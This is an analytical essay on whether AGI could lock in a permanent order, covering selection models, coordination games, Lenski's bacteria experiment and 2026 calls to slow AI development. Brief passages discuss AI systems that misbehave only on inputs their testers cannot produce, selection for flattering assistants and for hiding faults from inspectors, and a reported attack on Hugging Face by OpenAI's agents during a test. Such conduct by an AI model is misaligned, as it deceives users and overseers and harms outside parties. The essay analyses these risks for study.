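History gives little support to the idea of a permanent order. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and there has never been a world state. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles. This comparison works only if something slows history down, as friction slows the ball. He proposes that ending ageing and eventually running out of new technologies to discover could do so.

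Ending ageing might not by itself keep dictators in power much longer. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would rule only about four years longer. Rulers would still face the coups, invasions and revolts that remove them now, so loyal armies and police matter more to the argument than long lives.

A world state has been technically possible only recently, so its absence is weaker evidence against lock-in than it seems. Lock-in also may not require one. A treaty between two powers, or secure ownership of different star systems, could fix important features of the future, although *What is lock-in?* quotes an earlier definition by Riedel that assumes a single AGI decision-maker at the top.

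Finnveden and his co-authors concede that almost nobody may choose to build an institution whose goals they could never change, even if they could build one. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

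MacAskill answers that rulers have often tried to entrench their beliefs. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I banned the Mass and executed Catholics. This is good evidence that rulers want lasting control, but it also shows how quickly a successor could reverse their policies. The argument still depends on AGI giving future rulers the ability to prevent such reversals.

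Enforcement could also fail if somebody tampered with the software. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote code for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty that had to look legitimate to expert judges but secretly help one side cheat. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for destroying weapons it had kept. AGI might be better at both finding and hiding such tricks. Finnveden and his co-authors worry that in a highly centralised world, one successful hack could cause damage everywhere.

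Value drift is harder to rule out. Majority votes among copies can remove random changes, but not a mistake that all the copies make. Tests can also miss a system that misbehaves only when it sees an input that the testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a mathematical problem that is too hard for them. Supervisors could watch for unfamiliar inputs, and tools for reading an AI system's internal processes might reveal its intentions, but nobody knows how reliable those tools will become. Finnveden and his co-authors consider their arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could avoid new problems by stagnating.

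Distance is another difficulty, because an order from Earth could take about 130,000 years to reach the far edge of the Milky Way, too long for a central government to manage a settlement there. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that it wouldn't need to, because every expedition could carry the same values and an agreed procedure for settling differences if two settlements later met. Copying those values exactly would then be more important, since no one on Earth could correct a settlement that had drifted. The institution would also have to stop unauthorised settlers from leaving before its own expeditions. An alien civilisation could also disrupt this arrangement, although models suggest that we would not encounter one for billions of years.

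### Stability and goodness

A bad order could last as long as a good one. MacAskill thinks people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. A dictator who could design the population would not need secret police, because the citizens would sincerely love the regime. The regime's long survival and popularity would then not be evidence that it was good.

Even well-meaning people could make their mistakes permanent. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation takes over. If moral progress works the same way, parents who choose their children's values could end it even without a dictator. Maintaining the order could also do harm, because repeatedly testing and resetting AGI systems might be a serious wrong if they have experiences that matter morally.

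But some stability may be necessary for a good future. People might want a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation, and a long reflection would need protection too. Careful reflection might lead people with different starting values to similar conclusions. If so, it would matter less who first gained power, provided they let the reflection continue.

Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could resist all change except through a few processes its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The founders would still have to decide who can vote. If digital minds could vote and copy themselves, one faction could make enough copies to win a majority. If they couldn't vote, a human minority might rule over them indefinitely, and the people with the power to correct this would be the ones benefiting from it.

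## How fast selection overtakes accident

If a country or alliance made its institutions permanent in 2045, it would preserve whatever nineteen years of accidents and competition had left in place. Either could account for most of that result. Simple models aren't enough to determine which, but they show that it depends on whether small events reinforce themselves, how large a competitive advantage is, and how long it lasts before conditions change.

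### Accidents that add up, fade or reinforce themselves

In a random walk, where each year's step for better or worse adds to the ones before it, variance grows in proportion to time. A single deliberate push lasts forever but becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total. The model leaves out all feedback, although real accidents often provoke a response, such as stricter rules after a bank failure.

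If a force also pulls the world a tenth of the way back towards a centre each year, the typical distance from the centre levels off at about 2.3 steps. A push of one step shrinks to about an eighth of a step after twenty years, so early influence fades, much as it does in Tarsney's model. This version assumes the centre stays fixed. If the centre is what the law makes profitable, a new law can move it, and the force that shrank the push will then hold the world near the new centre.

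In Pólya's urn, accidents reinforce themselves because each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn. The urn starts with one ball of each of two colours, red and another. After n draws, every number of red draws from 0 to n is equally likely, so the variance of the red share of balls in the urn is n/(12(n + 2)). This variance rises from 0.028 after one draw to 0.082 after 98, when the urn holds a hundred balls, and never exceeds one twelfth, or about 0.083.

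Nearly all the variance in the final share is there by the hundredth ball, and it persists even as the chance to influence the result disappears. If the urn has reached fifty balls of each colour, one extra red ball raises the expected final share of red by only about 0.005, and it would take fifty extra red balls to match the effect of one added at the start. The final share in this urn will probably be within five percentage points of a half, even if someone adds one more ball. Across many finished urns, red shares range from 0 to 1, so someone who compared them might overestimate how easy this one is to influence.

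The urn model leaves out quality, since neither colour is better than the other. Nobody in it can invent a third colour or take balls out, either.

### Arthur's competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) applied similar reasoning to markets in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, which studies buyers who choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose half the buyers naturally prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. At first everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead over B follows a random walk. Once A is, say, ten sales ahead, the extra adoption has made it useful enough that even people who naturally prefer B buy it, and from then on its lead can only grow.

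If either technology locks in once it leads by ten sales, lock-in takes a hundred sales on average. Until then, giving away one copy of A always raises A's chance of winning by five percentage points. Afterwards the same gift has no effect, and the subsidy needed to bring buyers back to the losing technology grows with every further sale. Influence in this market therefore stays constant until lock-in and then disappears, rather than declining gradually as it does in the urn. People who wait for clear evidence that one technology is winning may wait until it is too late to help the other.

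Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, concluded that the technology that wins a market need not be the most efficient one, and that supply and demand alone are not enough to predict which one will win. Buyers who try to predict the winner can make lock-in more likely, because they choose whatever they expect others to choose. Arthur used the term "non-ergodicity" to mean that small early events in such markets do not always average out.

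The small events in the model are random, but whether an event looks random depends partly on the observer. *W. Brian Arthur*, the Santa Fe Institute's summary of his work, describes a company that gets ahead "by chance or clever strategy" and then dominates its market. A company that understands the feedback can sell at a loss until its lead is safe, and the result may look like an accident to everyone else. But if every company understands this, they may all sell at a loss, and luck would again decide the winner.

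This basic model leaves out new competitors, which can be so much better that they overcome the leader's advantage. For example, Myspace dominated social networking before Facebook overtook it.

### How long selection takes

A model of pure selection removes chance and gives one competitor a lasting advantage. Let p₀ be the share of companies that follow some practice at the start, p their share after t years, and s the practice's yearly growth advantage. Then

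ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + st.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, which is 0 for an even split and about −4.6 for a share of 1%. Selection adds s to it each year, so a practice with a 2% advantage takes about 230 years to spread from 1% to half of all companies, and one with a 30% advantage takes about 15 years.

| Yearly advantage | Share after 5 years | Share after 19 years | Years until half |
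|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 230 |
| 10% | 1.6% | 6% | 46 |
| 30% | 4% | 75% | 15 |
| 100% | 60% | Almost 100% | 5 |

Delaying AGI from 2027 to 2045 would therefore barely change how common a practice with a 2% advantage is, but it could make a rare practice with a 30% advantage the norm.

Campaigners who want the practice to spread could persuade more companies to adopt it now. Doubling its starting share to 2% brings the halfway point forward by 35 years if the advantage is 2%, but by only a little over two years if it is 30%. Either way, the same practice wins. A tax that halves the advantage doubles the wait, and one that reverses it makes the other practice win.

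If random events also move the log-odds by a typical amount σ each year, then after t years selection has moved them by st and accidents by about σ√t. Selection therefore overtakes accident after (σ/s)² years. If σ is 0.2, this takes a hundred years for an advantage of 2% and under six months for an advantage of 30%. At that point the better practice still has about a 16% chance of having lost ground, which falls to about 2% after four times as long.

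Accident matters most when a practice is new, because the first company to try it may go bankrupt for unrelated reasons. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the odds for genes in 1927. If each carrier of a new gene leaves 1.02 successors on average, a gene that starts with a single carrier has only about a 4% chance of surviving these early accidents. With 1.3 successors, the chance is about 42%. But people can invent a practice more than once. Twenty independent attempts at 4% each give a 56% chance that at least one succeeds. More time allows more attempts, so accident may determine only how long a useful practice takes to catch on.

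### Whether fast change interrupts selection

A *selective sweep* happens when an advantageous trait spreads through a whole population. Assadi argues that technology now changes too fast for institutions to complete such a sweep. He cites the saying that generals always fight the last war, a criticism that makes sense only if the next war will be different. An institution that suits one level of technology may still be spreading when the next level makes it useless. If technical progress later slows or stops, selection could have time to finish.

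The log-odds formula can test this. Suppose a coin toss every ten years decides whether a practice has a 2% advantage or a 2% disadvantage. Each decade then moves the log-odds up or down by 0.2. Over 230 years the typical net movement is about 1, compared with 4.6 if the advantage is steady. Assadi's argument works well in this case, because a practice that began at 1% of companies would typically end up between 0.4% and 2.6%, rather than reaching half.

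It works much less well if the yearly advantage is 30%. A single favourable decade raises the practice from 1% to 17%, and a second raises it to 80%. The outcome depends on the yearly advantage multiplied by the number of years before conditions change. If the product is well below 1, conditions change before selection has much effect. If it is 4 or 5, even a rare practice can take over before they change. The table shows the typical movement in log-odds over twenty years.

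| Yearly advantage | Direction may change every year | Direction may change every 5 years | Direction never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 3 | 6 |
| 100% | 4.5 | 10 | 20 |

The argument also requires the direction of selection to change, which may not happen for every trait. Assadi limits his claim to practices that help at one level of technology and not at others. Skill with cavalry is one such practice, but a willingness to reinvest profits may help a company in almost any conditions. Even a small bias matters over long periods. If the coin favours the 2% practice in 60% of decades, its average gain over 230 years is about as large as the typical random swing.

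Interrupted selection also doesn't protect rare practices from disappearing. Suppose ten companies in a thousand follow a practice whose 10% advantage may reverse every decade. Once the practice has had three more bad decades than good ones, the formula leaves it with about half a company, which in reality means none. The chance of this happening within 230 years is slightly more than half. Later good decades can't help the practice unless somebody revives it.

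### Fast copying in a fast-changing world

AI combines fast copying with fast change. Suppose the use of one AI system doubles every month relative to its rivals. It would go from 1% of the market to half in under seven months. But if a better system appeared after three months, the first would have reached only about 7% by then. Systems could keep replacing one another like this without any of them taking over.

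Features that successive systems share would face selection for much longer. If customers always prefer an assistant that flatters them, every generation of developers has a reason to build one. The traits that Hendrycks fears, such as hiding faults from inspectors, might also help a system in many conditions. Suppose such a trait has a steady advantage of 5% a year, while other conditions add or subtract 30% at random each year. By the rule above, selection overtakes accident after 36 years. After 19 years, the steady gain would be about 0.95 and the typical random swing 1.3, so selection would already matter a great deal, though less than accident. These figures are invented, and the answer is very sensitive to them. With a steady advantage of 10%, selection would overtake accident in nine years.

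When advantages are large, fast change does not prevent takeovers. In the last row of the table, even when the direction changes every year, the log-odds move by 4.5, almost enough to take something from 1% to 50%. Whatever dominates at a given moment will then depend heavily on recent conditions. If lock-in happened at that moment, its date would affect which values or institutions became permanent. The outcome could vary widely, but only someone who could choose the date or set the conditions could steer it.

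A longer wait for AGI might contain more technological eras or longer ones. If an advantage of 10% may reverse at the start of each era, four five-year eras produce a typical movement of 1. Doubling the wait to forty years raises this to 1.4 if there are twice as many eras, or to 2 if each era lasts twice as long, so selection goes further when eras are longer. If AGI is late because progress has stalled, there may therefore be fewer interruptions to protect practices that people value but that make them less competitive.

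### Rare mistakes and the very long run

Selection can also act on conventions, which are useful only if other people follow them. In an invented example, laboratories must each decide whether to share their safety research. The payoffs come from Simon Weidenholzer's survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (2010).

| A laboratory's choice | Payoff if the other shares | Payoff if the other keeps secrets |
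|---|---|---|
| Share | 4 | 0 |
| Keep secrets | 2 | 3 |

Both conventions are stable. If everyone shares, switching to secrecy lowers a laboratory's payoff from 4 to 2. If everyone keeps secrets, starting to share lowers it from 3 to 0. Sharing is better for everybody, but secrecy is *risk-dominant*, meaning it is the better choice against a laboratory equally likely to share or keep secrets. A laboratory does at least as well by keeping secrets once 40% of the others do.

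In models without mistakes, the starting point determines which convention lasts. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) added occasional mistakes to a game in which players know only some of what others did in the past and choose their best reply to it. He showed that when mistakes are very rare, players typically follow one convention almost all the time over the long run. Economists call this convention *stochastically stable*. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob reached a similar result in the same year for a population in which anyone may meet anyone else.

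Sharing is easier to upset than secrecy. With 101 laboratories, forty simultaneous mistakes can tip everyone from sharing into secrecy, but it takes sixty to tip them back. If mistakes are independent and very rare, sixty at once are far less likely than forty. The laboratories therefore spend almost all their time in secrecy, the worse convention, even if they start out sharing.

Selection may overtake accident far too slowly to matter. Suppose that each laboratory has a 1% chance of making a mistake each year and that all of them reconsider every year. The chance of forty or more mistakes in the same year is about one in 10⁵², so the starting point would decide the outcome for any period people could care about. Glenn Ellison concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) that history largely determines the outcome in large populations where everyone is equally likely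 to meet everyone else, but that evolutionary forces may determine it where people deal only with a few neighbours.

Suppose the 101 laboratories form a circle and each deals only with the two beside it. If one laboratory mistakenly keeps its results secret, each neighbour now has one secretive partner out of two, which is above the 40% threshold. If the neighbours reconsider before the first laboratory does, both will switch to secrecy. Their neighbours can then follow, and secrecy could spread around the circle in fifty years. Each year there is a 64% chance that at least one laboratory makes the first mistake. Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, extend this kind of analysis to other networks and find that change is slow in well-connected networks and fast in poorly connected ones, such as a grid where each member deals only with those nearby.

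Having few competitors can have the same effect as arranging them in a circle. Suppose only six laboratories matter and each has a 5% chance of making a mistake in any year. Two or more will make mistakes in the same year about once in thirty years, which can be enough to end sharing. Ending secrecy could take three mistakes in the same year, which happens only about once in 450 years. A delay of two decades could therefore be long enough for one bad year to replace sharing with secrecy, which is worse and hard to leave.

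The prediction depends on how people make mistakes and how they learn. Weidenholzer describes James Bergin and Barton Lipman's objection that people may experiment more when they are unhappy. If secretive laboratories deviate 1% of the time and sharing ones only 0.01%, the forty mistakes needed to end sharing are less likely than the sixty needed to end secrecy, so sharing prevails in the long run. In a large circle, though, secrecy still prevails, because a local mistake is enough to start it spreading.

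Weidenholzer also reports models in which the better convention wins because people copy whoever is most successful, instead of working out their best reply to current behaviour. Freedom to move can also help, because laboratories that want to share can form their own group, and others will join when they see how well it does. If some laboratories can't move, both conventions may survive. So people can influence which convention wins by deciding who deals with whom and who may leave, even if they can't prevent mistakes.

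All these models leave out foresight. The laboratories in them cannot make binding promises, or reward and punish one another over many rounds, as governments and companies can.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists can rerun the evolution of bacteria to see what would change, which historians can't do with human history. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of *Escherichia coli* and fed them small amounts of glucose. His team froze samples every 500 generations and could revive them later. *E. coli* reproduces so quickly that the populations had passed 70,000 generations by the time of *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, a later study of the experiment.

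Much of the evolution was repeatable. All twelve populations came to grow faster on glucose than their ancestor. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports that their cells also tended to become larger and that the parallel changes often involved the same genes. Selection should produce this pattern if it favors the same traits in every population.

The growth medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations no population evolved the ability to use it, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. Blount, Borland and Lenski report in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008) that bacteria able to use citrate had appeared in one population by generation 31,500. That population then became larger and more diverse.

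Blount and his co-authors considered two explanations for the ability. One was that it came from a single, extremely rare mutation. If so, reruns from any point in the population's past should be equally unlikely to repeat it. The other was that it came from an ordinary mutation that worked only because of earlier changes in that population. In that case, reruns from later samples should succeed more often.

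Blount and colleagues grew new populations from samples taken at twelve points in the population's history, tested about 40 trillion cells, and found only a handful of citrate users. None appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 bacteria sampled in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often. They concluded that by generation 20,000 the population had acquired at least one mutation that made the ability easier to evolve, without raising its general mutation rate.

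None of the ancestor's 8.4 trillion cells produced citrate users, so the ancestor's rate of doing so is very probably below one in 2.8 trillion. The later successes were few, so any estimate of how much the earlier changes raised that rate is much less exact.

*Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008), a Panda's Thumb blog post about the study, describes at least three steps: the enabling change by about generation 20,000, weak use of citrate from about 31,000, and a refinement at about 33,000 that made growth on citrate much faster. The first step brought no obvious benefit, so an observer at generation 25,000 would have had little reason to think this population special. Selection then turned a rare accident into the most conspicuous difference between the twelve populations, so accident and selection were not simply rivals here.

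In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note that after thirty years only one population could use citrate. They conclude that the innovation depended on keeping the potential for it until competition subsided. This suggests that early competition can close off later options when a change that helps immediately spreads and leaves its carriers less able to make a better one later.

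Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute how accidental the result was. They argue that the failure of other populations to evolve citrate use makes the ability look harder to evolve than it is. Experiments that select directly for citrate use have produced it much faster. These experiments don't refute the replay tests, which compared different samples under the same conditions, but they do show that an accident in one environment may be routine in another. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to steer an outcome, because changing the conditions may work better than waiting for luck.

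Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who thinks evolution is largely predictable, gives examples on a much larger scale in *Evolution* (2010). Bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of microbes, independently evolved rotating tails for swimming, and both groups include species adapted to extreme heat and salt. Many lineages evolving for billions of years may reach the same solutions despite different accidents along the way. Thirty years of observing twelve flasks can't rule this out, because the other eleven populations might all use citrate eventually.

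Repetition and contingency can also occur together. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports both in starving bacteria. It defines a contingent mutation as one that helps mainly because of earlier adaptive mutations. Such a mutation may be very likely once those have occurred, so an early accident can make the next few steps highly predictable.

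### From bacteria to societies

The citrate result is good evidence that selection doesn't always lead to the same outcome. The twelve populations had the same ancestor, the same food and strong competition, yet only one evolved the ability to grow on citrate. Countries start from different positions and face different conditions, so there is even less reason to expect identical outcomes from them.

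The experiment is much weaker evidence about how often accidents matter in human history. Even for bacteria, one population in twelve is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 38%. Lenski's bacteria also lived in almost constant conditions, so the experiment does not test Assadi's argument that changing conditions interrupt selection. Each flask held millions of cells, so much of the luck averaged out. There are only about two hundred countries and far fewer leading AI companies, so a single bankruptcy or assassination could matter much more.

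Ideas can also travel between countries, whereas the citrate users could not spread to the other flasks. If one society stumbles on a powerful technology, all the others may soon copy it. Copying makes countries more alike, but it also makes the original accident more important for the world as a whole. People can also recognise an opportunity before it brings any benefit. A government could protect a promising institution for twenty years while it was still a burden, but natural selection cannot favour a mutation because of what it will make possible later.

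AI systems resemble Lenski's bacteria more closely than countries do, because developers can save a system at many stages of training, restart it from each one and see how often a trait such as deception returns. If the trait returned from every stage, they would have to change the training conditions. If it returned only from copies saved after a certain stage, they could go back to an earlier copy and try to avoid whatever made the trait likely. Such tests could show how much accidents shape AI systems, but nobody can run them on the companies and governments that decide how to use those systems.

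## Whether coordination gets easier with time

Governments and companies face the same rivals year after year and can punish one another, so one that breaks an agreement may lose more later than it gains now. A longer wait for AGI could give them time to build trust. It could also bring in more rivals, any one of which might break the agreement.

### When a truce can hold

Suppose two governments decide each year whether to race ahead with the riskiest AI research or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In any single year, each government gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

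Suppose the game now repeats every year, and each government holds back until it catches the other racing, then races forever. A government that cheats gets 5 a year until the punishment starts k years later, and 1 a year after that. If δ is the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth (5 − 4δ^k)/(1 − δ). Cooperation can therefore hold when δ^k is at least 1/2.

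The weight δ depends on patience and on the chance that the contest will still be going on next year. Say a government values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's, and one side may win decisively in any year and end the contest. If it takes two years to punish a cheat, δ must be at least 0.71. A 40% yearly chance of a decisive win makes δ 0.57, so the truce fails. A 10% chance makes it 0.86, so the truce can hold. (The payoffs and probabilities are invented.)

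| Years before punishment starts | Smallest δ that works | Highest yearly chance of a decisive win (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 2% |

Faster inspection can make up for a shorter contest. Even with a 40% yearly chance of a decisive win, the truce can hold if punishment starts after one year instead of two. But governments have to recognise cheating before they can punish it, and Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argues that states' ability to tell cooperation from cheating affects how likely they are to cooperate.

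Passing this test makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each government expects the other to race, racing is still its best response, however patient both are.

A known final year undermines the truce even if that year is far away. In the last year, neither side can punish the other afterwards for cheating, so both race. Since both will race then, neither gains by holding back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the present. People in laboratory experiments often cooperate anyway until shortly before the end, but two governments that both expected AGI in 2045 would have good reason to distrust each other by 2043. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive helps sustain the truce, because neither side can tell which year is the last.

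A long time to AGI helps if a decisive win is unlikely while AGI is far off. In that case, the same governments might keep a truce through the 2030s and abandon it as AGI approached. The calculation also leaves out a strong temptation to cheat, because it gives a decisive win the same probability whether or not anyone does. Two years of secret research could make the cheat more likely to win, and the prize could be worth far more than 5.

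### More rivals, more breaches

If each member of a ban has a 2% chance of breaking it in any year, there is a 55% chance that all members of a three-member ban will comply for ten years. With thirty members, the chance is only 0.2%. Over nineteen years, the chance for three members falls to 32%.

In these figures, each breach is assumed to be final and independent of the others. Enforcement can change the result a great deal. If members detect and reverse nine out of ten breaches, thirty members have the same 55% chance of avoiding a lasting breach for ten years as three members without enforcement.

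A ban on dangerous AI needs more members as the AI gets cheaper to build. If building it takes enormous data centres, a few governments can supervise everyone able to do it. If chips and training methods improve until a medium-sized company can build it, an agreement between today's leaders will no longer be enough. Trust between the leaders could grow during those same years without offsetting the risk the newcomers add. For example, if each member's yearly chance of a breach halves over ten years but the number of members triples, the expected number of breaches a year rises by half.

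Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a one-off race in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013). Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. *Enmity* measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

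If every team knows the others' abilities, the leader can choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity between teams. A leader that is 0.2 ahead will choose 0.2 if enmity is 1, and 0.5 if enmity is 0.4. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by lowering its own safety level to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and abilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average lead falls from a third with two teams to an eleventh with ten, so the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 91%.

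Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities. This complicates the case for inspection. A truce needs inspectors to report whether a rival is keeping the rules, but they may also reveal how close the race is.

### Why states delay or reject a bargain

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One answer is private information. Each state knows its own strength better than its rival does, and may gain by exaggerating it. Another is the commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain that it will later have the power and a reason to break.

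AI makes it hard for rival governments to know each other's capabilities and to trust each other's promises. A government that reveals what its secret systems can do may help its rival copy them, and one that bluffs may get a better deal. More years of public releases and shared tests could reduce the uncertainty about capabilities, although each new generation of systems also creates new secrets. Assadi suggests that advanced lie detection, if it is possible, might help people coordinate. It could show whether current leaders mean to keep their promises, but not what their successors will do.

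Most work on repeated games treats a longer future as good for cooperation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows that a longer future can also delay agreement. States usually have many possible treaties and disagree about which is best, so they have to bargain over terms before they can enforce anything. If a treaty will last for decades, slightly better terms are worth a long wait.

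In the repeated game, for example, each government loses 2 units if they hold out for a year, because they race and get 1 instead of 3. One government might still hold out in the hope that its rival will then accept terms that give it an extra unit every year. With δ at 0.57, those terms are worth about 1.3 units, so it is better to settle now. With δ at 0.86, they are worth about 5.9, so holding out is better if the rival has more than about a one in three chance of giving in. Patience therefore makes the treaty enforceable but also gives both sides more reason to hold out for better terms. Fearon argues that this may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than earlier theories of cooperation do.

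Changes in relative power make bargaining harder still. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down and lead to war. Tingley shows that if one side expects to grow stronger, a higher chance of continued interaction makes war more likely, because the other side has more to lose from a future in which it is weaker.

Suppose China expects to make its own advanced chips by 2040. A treaty signed in 2030 that froze both countries' computing power would deny China that gain, while a treaty that allowed it to catch up would require the United States to trust a stronger China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He argues that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get an agreement that limits both countries.

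A long transition should make coordination easier if power shifts gradually, since the parties can adjust the terms of their agreement as they go. Twenty years of little change followed by a six-month leap to superintelligence would give them plenty of time to negotiate, but the agreement would then have to hold through a sudden shift in power.

### The fishers of Alanya

The ecologist Garrett Hardin named the tragedy of the commons in a 1968 article that described herders ruining a shared pasture by grazing too many animals on it. He believed appeals to conscience would fail and recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

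In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people sometimes solve coordination problems without the state imposing a solution. One of her examples is the fishery at Alanya, Turkey, where about a hundred fishers were fighting over the best spots in the early 1970s, sometimes violently. They needed more than ten years of trial and error to perfect their rules, which rotate the boats through numbered places. The boats move east each day until January and then west, because the fish migrate in one direction and later return.

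Rotation also makes cheating easy to detect. A fisher whose turn has come at a good spot will be there in the morning and will immediately catch anyone else who tries to take it. In the repeated game, this would make k almost zero. A cheater gains one day's catch, which is never enough to let them take over the whole sea.

Alanya is good evidence that time can help, since the fishers used a decade to test and correct their rules. But Ostrom also describes larger and more divided fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where people did not solve the same problem. There are fewer leading AI companies than there were fishers in Alanya, but the companies can hide much more from one another, and if one cheats successfully, the others might have no later chance to correct the rules.

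### Ozone, missiles and germs

Three arms control and environmental agreements show how much these conditions matter.

| Agreement | Parties | How they check one another | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Now every country, but few large producers at first | Trade and production reports, measurements of the air | Small: cheaper coolants and foams |
| American–Soviet and American–Russian nuclear limits (from 1972) | Two | Satellites, later also inspectors | Limited while both sides could retaliate |
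| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Almost every country | No inspectors | Possibly large, and easy to hide |

The Montreal Protocol has almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, even though it has slightly more members than the Biological Weapons Convention. Companies had substitutes to sell, poorer countries got extra time and money, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as others joined. Some cheating still occurred. Emissions of one banned gas began to rise after 2012, scientists reported the rise in 2018, and a year later they traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The delay of more than five years was tolerable because the cheating had only made foam cheaper to produce.

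Nuclear limits worked with much higher stakes, partly because missile silos are hard to hide from satellites. Fearon mentions that an implicit threat protected the satellites, since a country that shot down its rival's satellites would lose its own. It also helped that an extra hundred missiles gave neither side a decisive win while the other could still retaliate. The last treaty setting these limits expired in February 2026.

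The Biological Weapons Convention shows that decades of membership don't necessarily produce trust. The Soviet Union helped found it, then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this only in 1992. Countries negotiated for years over an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no such system.

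A few companies lead in AI, as a few did in the early chemical industry, and satellites can see large data centres much as they see missile silos. But better training methods, like biological weapons, can be developed in an ordinary building. Cheating on an AI agreement could also bring a larger gain than in any of these three cases if AGI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

Agreement also took a long time. Scientists warned about the ozone layer 13 years before the Montreal Protocol, and the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles came 27 years after Hiroshima. By then the number of nuclear powers had grown from one to five, and it has since reached nine. A delay of AGI from 2027 to 2045 would leave enough time for an agreement that took as long as the Montreal Protocol, but perhaps not for one that took as long as the missile limits. Even this comparison is optimistic,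 because it leaves out problems on which countries never signed an agreement.

### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such common knowledge matters in the repeated game because a player who expects others to race will race too.

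On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. His reasons for acting now were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face during a test that summer.

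Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger. But he thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones. If he is right, a year of delay helps more shortly before the critical period than long before it. This differs from Pólya's urn, where the earliest interventions have the most effect.

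Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was probably an attempt at regulatory capture, to get rules that protect them from competitors. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

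Bargaining theory would predict the Chinese objection, because a slower race helps preserve the current order. Domestic rivals can make the same complaint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

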